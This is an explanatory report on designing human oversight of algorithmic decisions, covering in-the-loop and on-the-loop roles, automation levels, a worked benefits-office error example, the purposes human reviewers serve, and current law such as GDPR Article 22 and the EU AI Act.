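# Designing human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of algorithmic decisions

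## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

Human oversight of algorithmic decisions means having people approve, watch or correct the output of a system that scores, recommends or decides. Courts, welfare offices, hospitals, banks and employers all use it, and people usually describe it with two phrases. A *human in the loop* must act before a decision can take effect, for example by approving it. A *human on the loop* watches a process that runs without them and can stop, change or override it.

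The system is software that takes data about a case and produces an output that settles or shapes the decision. It need not involve machine learning; *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), also covers systems that apply fixed rules. Some systems produce only a score. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a tool called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending and left the decision about custody to officers. Others recommend an answer, as when image-reading software suggests a category for a mammogram and a radiologist accepts or changes it. Still others make decisions that take effect without anyone acting on the individual case. In 2020 Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received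 lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

These forms are harder to distinguish in practice. Durham's officers made the final decisions, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. According to the guide, a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation".

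### Where the loop came from

The loop was originally a control loop, in which a controller senses the state of a machine, acts on it, senses the result, and acts again. A person steering a remote arm with a joystick is part of that loop. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, recounts that engineers had difficulty with this arrangement in the 1960s, when they tried to operate machines in space from the ground. Because the signal was delayed, an operator had to make a small move, wait for the picture to come back, and then make another. In 1967 he and Ferrell described supervisory control as a way around the delay. The person sends goals and constraints to a computer at the far end, the computer does the fast sensing and moving, and the person monitors and steps in when something goes wrong.

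*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a scale of ten levels of automation for underwater robots, from a person doing everything to a machine acting alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published an influential later version in 2000.

The debate on autonomous weapons then paired "in the loop" with "on the loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by whether they fire only on a human command (in the loop), fire under an operator who can override them (on the loop), or fire with no human input (out of the loop). The report cites a US Air Force forecast that people would increasingly move from in the loop to on the loop. It also describes a defence system against rockets and mortars whose operator has half a second to override it, according to the military writer Peter W. Singer. Human Rights Watch therefore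 classed weapons whose supervision is too limited to matter with those that have no supervision. States have still not agreed on rules. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that UN talks in November 2026 ended with 128 countries due to keep talking until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations.

### A gate or a switch

As the phrases spread to machine learning and office software, they came to cover very different jobs. People now use "human in the loop" for both an annotator who labels training examples whenever a learning system's prediction is uncertain and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose to stop defining the person's role by position relative to the loop and look instead at what the person's contribution causes.

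Under their definition, a person is in the loop of a decision process if no run of the process can effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if every default run produces a decision without them, but they can intervene to prevent, modify or override that decision, or the process itself. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes. "Decision" here covers any output, including a score or a recommendation, whether or not the law treats a score as a decision.

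A judge who consults a risk score before ruling on parole is in the loop, because there is no ruling until the judge makes one. An operator watching a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard is on the loop, because the robots keep picking items unless the operator stops them.

The word "effectively" covers the overseer who looks and does nothing. If a decision cannot take effect without a sign-off, the person who gives it is in the loop, even if they click "approve" all day without reading. If no sign-off is necessary, a watcher who lets a decision pass has made no causal difference to it, although they might well have stopped a bad one. A watcher who does step in becomes necessary to that particular outcome, just as someone whose sign-off is required would be, so the two roles can look identical when the person acts. The quickest way to tell them apart is to find out whether decisions would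 still take effect if the person were absent.

Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on the process. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. A job description that puts someone "in the loop" of a system without naming the decision omits the most important detail.

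The older ten-level scale does not mark this distinction. The version below follows the list in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the US aviation regulator's design standard, and is numbered from the least automation to the most. To show where the distinction falls, it adds a column that the published scale does not have, for what happens if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the system does | If the person does nothing |
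|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time to veto, then acts | The system acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The system has acted |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The system has acted |
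| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it judges this necessary | The system has acted |
| 10 | Acts autonomously | The system has acted |

At level 5, the system needs a person's approval before it acts, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. This is one of nine steps on the scale, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind because the person's role shifts from authorizing actions to stopping them.

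Replacing required approval with a veto window can barely change the screen, where the reviewer sees the same recommendation and the same two buttons, plus a countdown. The change matters most when there are too few reviewers for the work. If approval is required, cases pile up and claimants wait, whereas a veto window lets decisions go out on time even when nobody has examined them. A manager who looks only at the backlog will prefer the veto window, and may not notice that some decisions are no longer reviewed.

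### When a person on the loop can act

A switch is only as useful as its timing allows, and Baum and Laux separate three modes.

*Synchronous* oversight happens while a decision can still change. The standard example is a warehouse operator who sees a robot heading the wrong way and halts it. The intervention can also be slow. If an office holds its decisions overnight so that a person can pull some out of the batch before they take effect, the oversight is still synchronous.

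*Asynchronous* oversight happens after the system has made its decisions. For example, a bank employee might review the previous week's loan refusals every Monday, find that the system has been treating seasonal workers badly, and have the settings changed. This helps future applicants but doesn't change the earlier refusals. Correcting those requires a separate procedure, such as an appeal.

In *anticipatory* oversight, a person sets in advance the limits within which the system may act. Emergency braking in a car is too quick for any driver to correct, but someone can adjust how sensitive the brakes are, perhaps within a range fixed by law. This is close to ordinary design. Baum and Laux count it as oversight of a running process only if the limits apply to a live system, fit a particular place of use, and can be revised as people see how the system behaves.

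Only the synchronous mode lets a person change an individual decision. In the other two, people work on the process, which may be better when decisions are very fast or very numerous. But under those two modes, a claimant who hears that "a human oversees the system" could reasonably but wrongly suppose that someone was able to stop the letter they have just received.

### Who counts as an overseer

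Baum and Laux conclude from their definitions that oversight is always a role *on* the loop, which many practitioners would find odd. An overseer supervises a process from outside, whereas someone who must act for the process to run is part of it. They also require an overseer to be systematically prepared, and able to monitor and intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. An official who has to approve every case, and does so without thinking, is in the loop but does not provide oversight. One person can hold both roles, but the job must be designed to deal with the conflicts this creates.

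Common usage is looser. Lawyers often equate oversight with having a human in the chain of decision. The EDPS describes oversight as the active involvement of at least one "human operator" who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats "human in the loop" as itself a way of embedding oversight in decision-making. Even *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Baum and Laux co-wrote, gives a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient as an example of real-time oversight. But in a worked example about brain scans, the same paper treats the front-line radiologists as users of the tool and assigns oversight to a senior colleague who audits them.

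Another, deeper disagreement is about what to measure. Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements by how much the person can contribute to the answer. In "trivial monitoring" the person can only stop the process. In an "endpoint action" the system hands over once and the person finishes the job, and in "involved interaction" the work passes back and forth an indefinite number of times. Their example of trivial monitoring is a driver whose route planner offers a single route, which the driver can only accept or reject. By the causal test, a compulsory yes-or-no decision like this is a gate. A role can therefore be indispensable to a process and still leave the person almost nothing to decide, so it is worth assessing a proposed role separately on each measure.

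In this report, *overseer* means anyone whose job is to check or correct an algorithmic decision process, whether in the loop or on it. The strict usage is tidier, but anyone designing these roles will encounter statutes, contracts and colleagues that call the approving official the overseer. A *reviewer* is an overseer who examines individual cases.

### A benefits office with 1,000 cases a day

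In an invented example, a benefits office has 1,000 claims up for renewal every working day. A system reads each file and recommends either renewing or stopping the payment, and 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The office has ten reviewers with six working hours each, or 3,600 minutes in total. If they review every case, each reviewer handles 100 cases a day and has 3.6 minutes per case to open the file, compare the recommendation with the evidence and record a decision. On average, five of those 100 recommendations would be wrong, and nothing would show the reviewer which five.

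Two rates describe how well the reviewers do. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that they correct. An *override* is any decision to depart from the system's recommendation, and the *false-override rate* is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewers overturn. Suppose they correct 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations and overturn 19 of the 950 correct ones. Their catch rate is 60 per cent and their false-override rate is 2 per cent. The office then sends out 39 wrong decisions, 20 that the reviewers missed and 19 that they created, compared with 50 if it had used the system alone.

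That is an improvement, but it depends on a low false-override rate. If that rate rises to 5 per cent and the catch rate stays the same, the reviewers overturn 47 or 48 correct recommendations a day, and total errors rise to about 67, more than with no review. Review stops reducing errors at 30 false overrides a day, a little over 3 per cent of correct recommendations. Because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one in this office, each percentage point added to the false-override rate cancels out a nineteen-point gain in the catch rate. The count also treats all errors alike, although a family whose payment stops by mistake is in a different position from one whose payment wrongly continues.

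The usual worry about reviewers, though, is that they overturn too few decisions. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when the evidence contradicts it. The FAA distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts a recommendation without checking it or despite contrary information. For example, the reviewer approves a recommendation to stop a payment even though the file contains a payslip showing that the claimant still qualifies. In an error of omission, the system fails to flag a problem and the reviewer, seeing no warning, misses it too. Experts are also susceptible. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

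However, a low catch rate does not prove automation bias. Three reviewers could approve the same wrong stop for different reasons. One reads the payslip and approves the stop anyway, another has only 3.6 minutes and doesn't reach the payslip, and the third has a file without a payslip. Only the second would clearly benefit from more time, while the third needs a file that includes the payslip.

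## Deciding what the human is there to achieve

A benefits office needs to decide why it employs human reviewers before it decides how many to hire, what to put on their screens or how long to give them per case. It might employ them to catch wrong decisions to stop payments, to explain decisions to claimants, to answer for those decisions, or because a system without human reviewers would look bad. A reviewer who approves a wrong stop has failed only if their job is to catch such errors. Catch rates and false-override rates measure error correction and are almost no help in judging how well reviewers serve the other purposes.

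Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that even lawmakers who deliberately require a human rarely say what that person should accomplish, so nobody can later tell whether the requirement worked. The three law professors disagree about how far to trust algorithms, but they agree on nine roles a person might fill. The list isn't exhaustive, one person can fill several roles, and some roles have nothing to do with making decisions more accurate.

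### Nine roles

Crootof and colleagues specify the necessary power and information for only a few of the roles. Most entries in the last three columns below are inferred from how they describe the work.

| Role | Purpose | Power needed | Information needed | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong, ill-fitting or biased results | To change the result | Evidence about the case beyond the system's output; for bias, figures across many cases | Fewer wrong decisions than the system makes alone, counting errors the person adds |
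| Resilience | Cope when the system breaks down | To stop the system and take over | Warning of the failure, and knowledge of how to do the work by hand | Failures end sooner and do less harm |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | None over the result | The actual grounds of the decision | The affected person gets the true reasons and can use them to contest the decision |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person with respect | To hear the person and act on what they say | The person's own account | The person had a hearing that could have mattered |
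| Accountability | Answer for the decision | The final say | Enough to form a judgement, and time to form it | Whoever answers for the outcome could have changed it |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | None | None | Onlookers feel reassured, whether or not they should |
| Friction | Slow the system, or its adoption | To delay or withhold action | Perhaps none | Harm slows down, at a tolerable cost in waiting |
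| Warm body | Preserve a human job | None | None | People keep their jobs |
| Interface | Help people use the system | To enter information and pass on results | The system's vocabulary and the user's situation | People get through the process and understand the outcome |

Correction takes several forms, which have different requirements. The most familiar is plain error correction. Crootof and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. If they did not answer an automated questionnaire, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no person involved. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed, which is still a dreadful rate. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding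 of fraud.

Situational correction deals with results that suit most people but not the one in question. Software might calculate the risk of an operation as if a blood transfusion were available, while the doctor knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one. The doctor needs a fact that the software lacks and the freedom to act on it. Bias correction requires figures for whole groups, because a reviewer who opens one file at a time cannot see that the system treats one group of claimants worse than the rest. The reviewer probably also needs control over the system's settings.

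Someone whose role is to explain refusals to claimants has to know what produced them, but doesn't need the power to reverse them. Without that knowledge, they can only make up a plausible explanation afterwards, which may satisfy the claimant just as well as the true one would.

The dignitary role is the hardest to specify. Its strong form holds that being judged by a machine reduces a person to an object, and that human involvement is respectful in itself. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker form more palatable, in which the human matters because of what they do, such as listening to the person's circumstances or letting them object. Designers can work with the weaker form because it consists of tasks that someone can check. The strong form leaves it unclear whether a reviewer whom the claimant never meets confers any dignity.

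An official who is accountable for a decision needs the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Without these, the official is only there to take the blame, and whoever writes the job description risks creating such a role.

Crootof and colleagues suspect that many of the humans now in the loop are stand-ins. Friction roles, which slow a system down, and warm-body roles, which preserve human jobs, sound just as empty but are easier to defend. Someone who worries about high-frequency trading might want a person to approve each trade because people are slow. Protecting jobs is also a respectable aim, although it puts the reviewer's interests ahead of those of the people subject to the system's decisions. It becomes a problem when a profession presents job protection as error correction. A better algorithm might reduce errors more cheaply, but nobody can discuss that option honestly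 while the real aim is hidden.

### The case for accuracy

Choosing the human's role becomes difficult when the role reduces accuracy. An *institutional goal* is anything an institution wants from a decision process, which may include reasons, fair treatment or accountability as well as correct answers. Many scholars think correct answers should nearly always take priority.

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) credits algorithms with reducing cognitive biases and avoiding errors such as miscalculation, poor recall and mistyping. Algorithms also reduce *noise*, meaning unwanted variation between judgements that ought to match. Two claimants with identical files can get different answers because different officials opened them, or because the same official opened them on different days. Ten reviewers with 3.6 minutes per case will not treat identical files identically,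 as a fixed algorithm does.

Better prediction by machines adds to the case. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites an estimate by Berk, Sorenson and Barnes that about 20 per cent of defendants in domestic violence cases released under judges' decisions reoffended, and that machine-led decisions could cut this to 10 per cent. Huq also recalls that in 2018, under community pressure, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human choices and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

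Coglianese and Lai, in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), argue that machines should be compared with actual human decision-making at a particular task, not with an ideal official. Machines are flawed, but human decisions also come from processes, in brains and bureaucracies, that suffer from fatigue, prejudice and groupthink and are hardly transparent. Langford (2020), in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, similarly asks critics of automated public decisions to bring evidence and to weigh human failure against machine failure.

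In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), Orly Lobel goes further and argues for a right to an automated decision alongside any right to a human one. If people in the loop make a process worse, the law should sometimes keep them out of it.

The strongest form of this argument is moral. A wrongly stopped payment can leave a family unable to pay the rent. An office that keeps a less accurate process because it feels more humane imposes that harm on families who never agreed to it.

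Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), accept that human decisions are often awful, but they deny that a machine makes the same decision with the flaws removed. Machines work best with what an institution can count, so a switch to machines changes which considerations carry weight. This objection has more force when a benefits office decides whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an interview than when it checks whether their income exceeded a limit, because only the income question clearly has a right answer. A system could predict very accurately how officials usually rule on such excuses without assessing whether this claimant's excuse was good.

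### Goals other than accuracy

In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of the US Social Security disability programme, Jerry Mashaw described three models of what makes an administrative decision just. Under *bureaucratic rationality*, officials carry out the programme's rules accurately and at reasonable cost. Under *professional treatment*, an expert works out what the client needs and tries to provide it. Under *moral judgment*, a decision-maker hears the people concerned and settles what they deserve. A benefits office needs checkers under the first model, caseworkers under the second, and something close to a judge under the third. The argument based on accuracy is strongest for someone who already accepts the first model.

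In practice, institutions mix the models. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult a computed risk score for reoffending, but ruled that the score could not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community. Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, interprets this as an attempt to fit a tool built on bureaucratic rationality into a process of moral judgment. He contrasts it with Australia's "robo-debt" scheme for automated welfare debts, which he considers a straightforward failure to attend to the norms of administrative justice.

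One value at stake is individual justice, which Reuben Binns describes in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) as the idea that people deserve to be treated as unique individuals and assessed case by case. A statistical system has trouble providing this because it generalises. It treats a claimant as past data suggest for people with similar records, and adding more variables only makes that group smaller. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) treats it as a principle of government that decisions should respond to individual circumstances, which rigid rules do not. He does not conclude that adding an overseer solves the problem, because he thinks oversight requirements often lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms.

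Officials generalise too, often from fewer cases, but they can notice when a case does not fit and consider something that the forms do not cover. They may not do so with 3.6 minutes per file.

Reasons have a value of their own. Frederick Schauer, whom Huq quotes, described giving reasons as a way of "opening a conversation rather than forestalling one". A claimant who hears only that they are ineligible can't tell whether to send a payslip, find a lawyer or give up. Some of the value of reasons comes from improving accuracy, because they expose mistakes, but most people would still want to know why the state had stopped their money even if the answer exposed no mistake.

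In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgement on grounds of democratic equality, a defence meant to hold even if machines get better results. They argue that people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves, as jurors are. A juror knows they could one day be the defendant, but no machine is in that position, however accurate it becomes. This *role-reversibility* fits a jury better than a benefits office, whose salaried staff may be unlikely ever to make a claim. It also requires the human to do the judging. If an official only clicks "approve" on a machine's verdict, their ability to swap places with the claimant has no effect on the decision.

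### Is there a right to a human decision?

Many governments have turned some of these intuitions into a proposed right. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the supporters of such a right. Some proposals would let people contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, some would let them opt out of the AI from the start, and others would exclude machines from certain decisions. A benefits office could handle appeals with a small team, but opt-outs would require staff who can decide a claim from scratch.

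Huq rejects all the usual justifications for such a right. He first asks what the right could mean. People select the data and shape the tool, so every machine decision already contains human judgement. The right must therefore concern human judgement *after* the system has classified someone, and its defenders have to explain why the timing matters so much.

He thinks that automated decisions may even be better for claimants' dignity. In a mass system, claimants who get a human decision-maker have their failings reviewed quickly by a stranger who may take a dislike to them. Some people would find an impersonal process less humiliating. Having a human decide also doesn't guarantee that claimants will understand the decision, because human minds are opaque too, and states make many lawful decisions without giving reasons.

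The most sympathetic case for the right is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies by considering everyone who would use the right. Whether people appeal may depend more on their wealth and education than on the merits of their cases, some appellants will be undeserving, and reviewers have no easy way to tell them apart. He cites evidence that human overrides often add errors. He also argues that new facts make no difference where the law is a closed rule, and that if a system keeps missing a relevant fact, the agency should fix the system for everyone rather than correct errors one appeal at a time.

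The argument about closed rules is weaker than it looks. An income limit makes most of a claimant's life irrelevant, but it doesn't make the recorded income correct, and a bad record was Taylor's problem. A claimant with a payslip has information that the system lacks. Even so, this claimant only needs a way to add the payslip to the file, and an upload page that reran the calculation might be enough, with nobody in the loop. A person is harder to replace where someone has to judge what the evidence is worth or whether an excuse is good enough. Huq's doubts are therefore a much stronger objection to a general right than to an institution's use of a human for a particular purpose.

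Huq proposes an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human decision. Cary Coglianese discusses Huq's article in *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, and presents the idea as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. The idea is attractive, but an institution still has to choose its goal, because a decision can be better by being correct more often or by giving the person affected a chance to answer.

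### What people consider fair

Coglianese also suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. Existing studies are mixed on whether the public has this preference.

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) ran one of the more useful experiments because they varied how much the human did. They gave 1,598 people in the United States short descriptions of three government decisions: where police should carry out body searches, which students a school should admit, and where refugees should settle. Each participant read about one procedure in all three settings and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

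| Procedure | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| An algorithm advises, and the official always does their own analysis | 5.20 |
| A human decides without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| An algorithm advises, and the official only sometimes does their own analysis | 4.84 |
| An algorithm decides, and nobody can override it | 4.64 |

The ratings spanned little more than half a point, and even the fully automated procedure scored above the midpoint of the scale. The two middle procedures did not differ significantly. People considered an official who usually relied only on the algorithm about as fair as an official who did all the work.

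Beliefs about accuracy explain part of this. With participants' backgrounds taken into account, the thorough hybrid procedure scored 0.25 points higher than the purely human one. When the researchers also adjusted for how accurate people thought each procedure was, that advantage fell to 0.11. The penalty for full automation fell only from 0.25 to 0.21, so people seem to dislike a machine that nobody can overrule for some reason other than the errors they expect.

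The participants came from Amazon's online task marketplace. Almost two thirds were men, and about half were under 35. They spent roughly eight minutes on the descriptions and had nothing at stake. None of the settings was a benefits claim. These are reasons not to rely heavily on the exact numbers.

The earlier studies that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review found mixed results on whether people prefer algorithms or humans. Using a representative US sample, Wang (2018) found that people liked algorithms less than other expert procedures for bail decisions. Simmons (2018), with 600 participants, found no difference in perceived fairness between bail decisions by judges who had help from a computer program and by judges who did not. Students surveyed by Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) rated an admissions algorithm as fairer than a human committee. Miller and Keiser (2021) found that Black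 participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that their local police department employed too few Black officers. Nagtegaal (2021) found that public employees considered humans fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify and algorithms fairer for simpler ones. People apparently compare the algorithm with the particular human they expect to get.

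Sunstein and Gaffe would treat some of these preferences as mistakes. They list several causes of resistance to algorithms, including a wish to stay in control, a belief that experts have special knowledge, and a tendency to forgive human errors more readily than machine errors. That last tendency is hard to defend when the errors are the same, but wanting control over one's own affairs is not obviously a mistake, even if it leads to worse results.

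Public opinion matters to institutions for practical reasons. Research associated with Tom Tyler links fair treatment to later compliance with the law, although Huq notes that other scholars have challenged this evidence. But a high rating for perceived fairness does not show that an institution was entitled to make the decision, followed the law or gave its true reasons. People rate the procedure described to them, so an office could raise its ratings by telling claimants that an official reviews every case without saying how long the review takes. Crootof and colleagues similarly note that people who give reasons for a decision can make it appear more legitimate whether or not their explanations are accurate.

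Surveys are still good evidence of what people value and what they will tolerate. To use them well, a designer should describe the role to respondents as it really works, including the 3.6 minutes, and check whether they still rate it as highly.

### What the role is worth

If asked whether they want accuracy, reasons or respect, most institutions will want all three. They would reveal more by saying whether they would still want the human if the human made decisions less accurate, and how many extra wrong decisions they would accept.

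If the answer is none, the role is corrective, even if people describe it differently, and the institution should drop or change it if it fails to reduce errors. If the answer is some, the role serves another goal, which the institution should name. It should then check that the role achieves that goal and look for a way to achieve it that gives up less. The answer could also be unlimited. Someone who believes in role-reversible juries might keep them however good the machines became. But in a benefits office, an unlimited answer more likely means that nobody has thought about the families affected by the decisions.

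In the worse version of the benefits office example, review raises the number of wrong decisions from 50 a day to about 67. A manager who wants to keep the reviewers because "claimants deserve a person" is accepting about 17 extra wrong decisions a day. That might be defensible if claimants got something in return, but these reviewers never speak to a claimant or write a reason, so they provide none of the benefit of a dignitary role.

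Even "correct payments" turns out to be ambiguous. Assume, again purely for illustration, that each day the system recommends stopping 100 payments, 10 of them wrongly, and renewing 900, 40 of them wrongly. In the more favourable version of the example, reviewers catch 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and overturn only 2 per cent of correct ones. If those rates apply equally to stops and renewals, the daily results look like this:

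| Arrangement | Payments wrongly stopped | Payments wrongly renewed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Reviewers check all 1,000 cases | 21 | 18 | 39 |
| Reviewers check only the 100 stops, and make no mistakes | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Staff explain the 100 stops but cannot change them | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Checking every decision produces the fewest errors but more than doubles the number of people who wrongly lose their money. Reviewers restore payments to 6 of the 10 wrongly stopped claimants, but they also wrongly stop about 17 of the 860 correct renewals. Real reviewers might well be more reluctant to stop a payment than to restore one, which would reduce the number of wrong stops. Still, an office that reported only its total errors would not notice that more people were wrongly losing their money. It has to decide how many wrong renewals it would accept to prevent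 one wrong stop before it can tell whether its reviewers are succeeding.

Suppose the office also wants claimants to get reasons. The 3,600 minutes of staff time can cover either every case at 3.6 minutes each or the 100 stops at 36 minutes each. In 36 minutes, someone could read the file, work out what led to the recommendation, telephone the claimant and write a proper letter. But the 40 wrong renewals would then go through unreviewed. An office that cares mainly about total errors would review every case instead, since most of the errors are among the renewals.

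More staff would ease the shortage of time, but the two jobs would still conflict. A corrector should form an independent view of the evidence, while someone explaining the system's decision has to report the system's reasons faithfully, even if they are bad. When one person does both jobs and agrees with the system for different reasons, it is unclear whether the letter should give that person's reasons or the system's.

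Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals has this difficulty. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) quotes the journalist Todd Feathers's account of a tool that reads hearing transcripts and evidence, then recommends a ruling with its own analysis. A human referee who agrees signs and issues the decision. One who disagrees revises the document, and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The state hoped to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. The plan may work well if the goal is to produce a document with reasons in it, but if the goal is to tell claimants why a responsible official ruled against them, it works only when the referee has actually reasoned the way the tool did. Five minutes gives the referee little time to determine whether that is so.

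The benefits office could have one group correct decisions and another explain them. The explainers would not need the power to change a decision, but they would need a quick way to send a case back. Otherwise, an explainer who finds the missing payslip during the telephone call will have to spend the rest of the 36 minutes explaining a decision they know is wrong.

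## What the law requires of the human role

Once the benefits office has decided what its reviewers should achieve, it has to check which roles the law allows. Lawmakers have used three techniques, sometimes within the same law, to keep people involved in automated decisions. They restrict significant decisions that no person helped to make, require that someone be able to oversee the system effectively, or make the institution prove that its staff did more than follow the system's output.

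The table shows the law as of December 2026. A *deployer* is the organisation that uses a system under its own authority, and a *provider* is the one that supplies it.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the human must be able to do | Who has to show it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR, Article 22) | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects, based solely on automated processing | Take a real part in the decision or, where the law permits automation, usually reconsider it on request | The organisation responsible for the data | May 2018 |
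| EU AI Act (Articles 14 and 26) | Use of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses eligibility for public benefits | Understand the system, disregard or override its output, and stop it | The provider for the design, the deployer for the staffing | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| UK GDPR (Articles 22A to 22D) | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Reconsider the decision when the person affected asks | The organisation responsible for the data | 5 February 2026 |
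| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal system that makes or supports a decision about a client | Make the final decision, at the two higher of four impact levels | The department, in a published assessment | April 2020 |
| California's SB 947 | An employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss a worker | Corroborate the output from other information, or reject it | The employer, which must also notify the worker | 1 July 2027 |
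| Colorado's SB 26-189 and its rules | An output materially influences a decision in a covered field | Reconsider an adverse decision on request, using primary evidence | The deployer, if it denies that the output had any influence | 1 January 2027 |

### Decisions that no person helped to make

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit has such an effect. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

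The reach of Article 22 of the GDPR depends largely on the word "solely" in the phrase "based solely on automated processing". The EU's data protection authorities warned in early guidance that organisations could not avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision had to consider the relevant data. Baum and Laux note that people widely interpret the article as requiring a human in the loop. On that interpretation, a veto window would not be enough, because a decision that nobody reviewed would still take effect.

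The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the agency would have no duty to explain the score to applicants, and the lender, which would have that duty, could not explain it.

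Adding a human after the score therefore does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22. It is less clear how heavily that human must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A benefits office can't determine how heavily its reviewers rely on the system by counting how often they agree with it. In the better version of the example, reviewers override 49 of the 1,000 recommendations and follow 951. Flawless reviewers would follow 950, and reviewers who overturned 49 cases at random would also follow 951, so a high agreement rate might reflect either careful review or none.

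California has tried to define the necessary human involvement. Its new privacy regulations take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover larger businesses that use a system to make significant decisions without such involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that does not meet these requirements must, with some exceptions, offer people either a way to opt out of the system or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The regulations do not cover public benefits.

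The United Kingdom has moved away from a general ban on solely automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR let organisations automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided that they inform those people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so an office that handles disability claims has less freedom than one that only checks incomes. A decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. In its guidance, the UK regulator has long considered whether a person reviews the decision before it takes effect and has discretion to alter it.

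For many British claimants, the new articles move the guarantee of human involvement from before the decision to after it. The benefits office could let its system stop payments, with a small team to handle objections. If claimants didn't object, perhaps because they didn't understand the letter, no human would ever be involved in their case.

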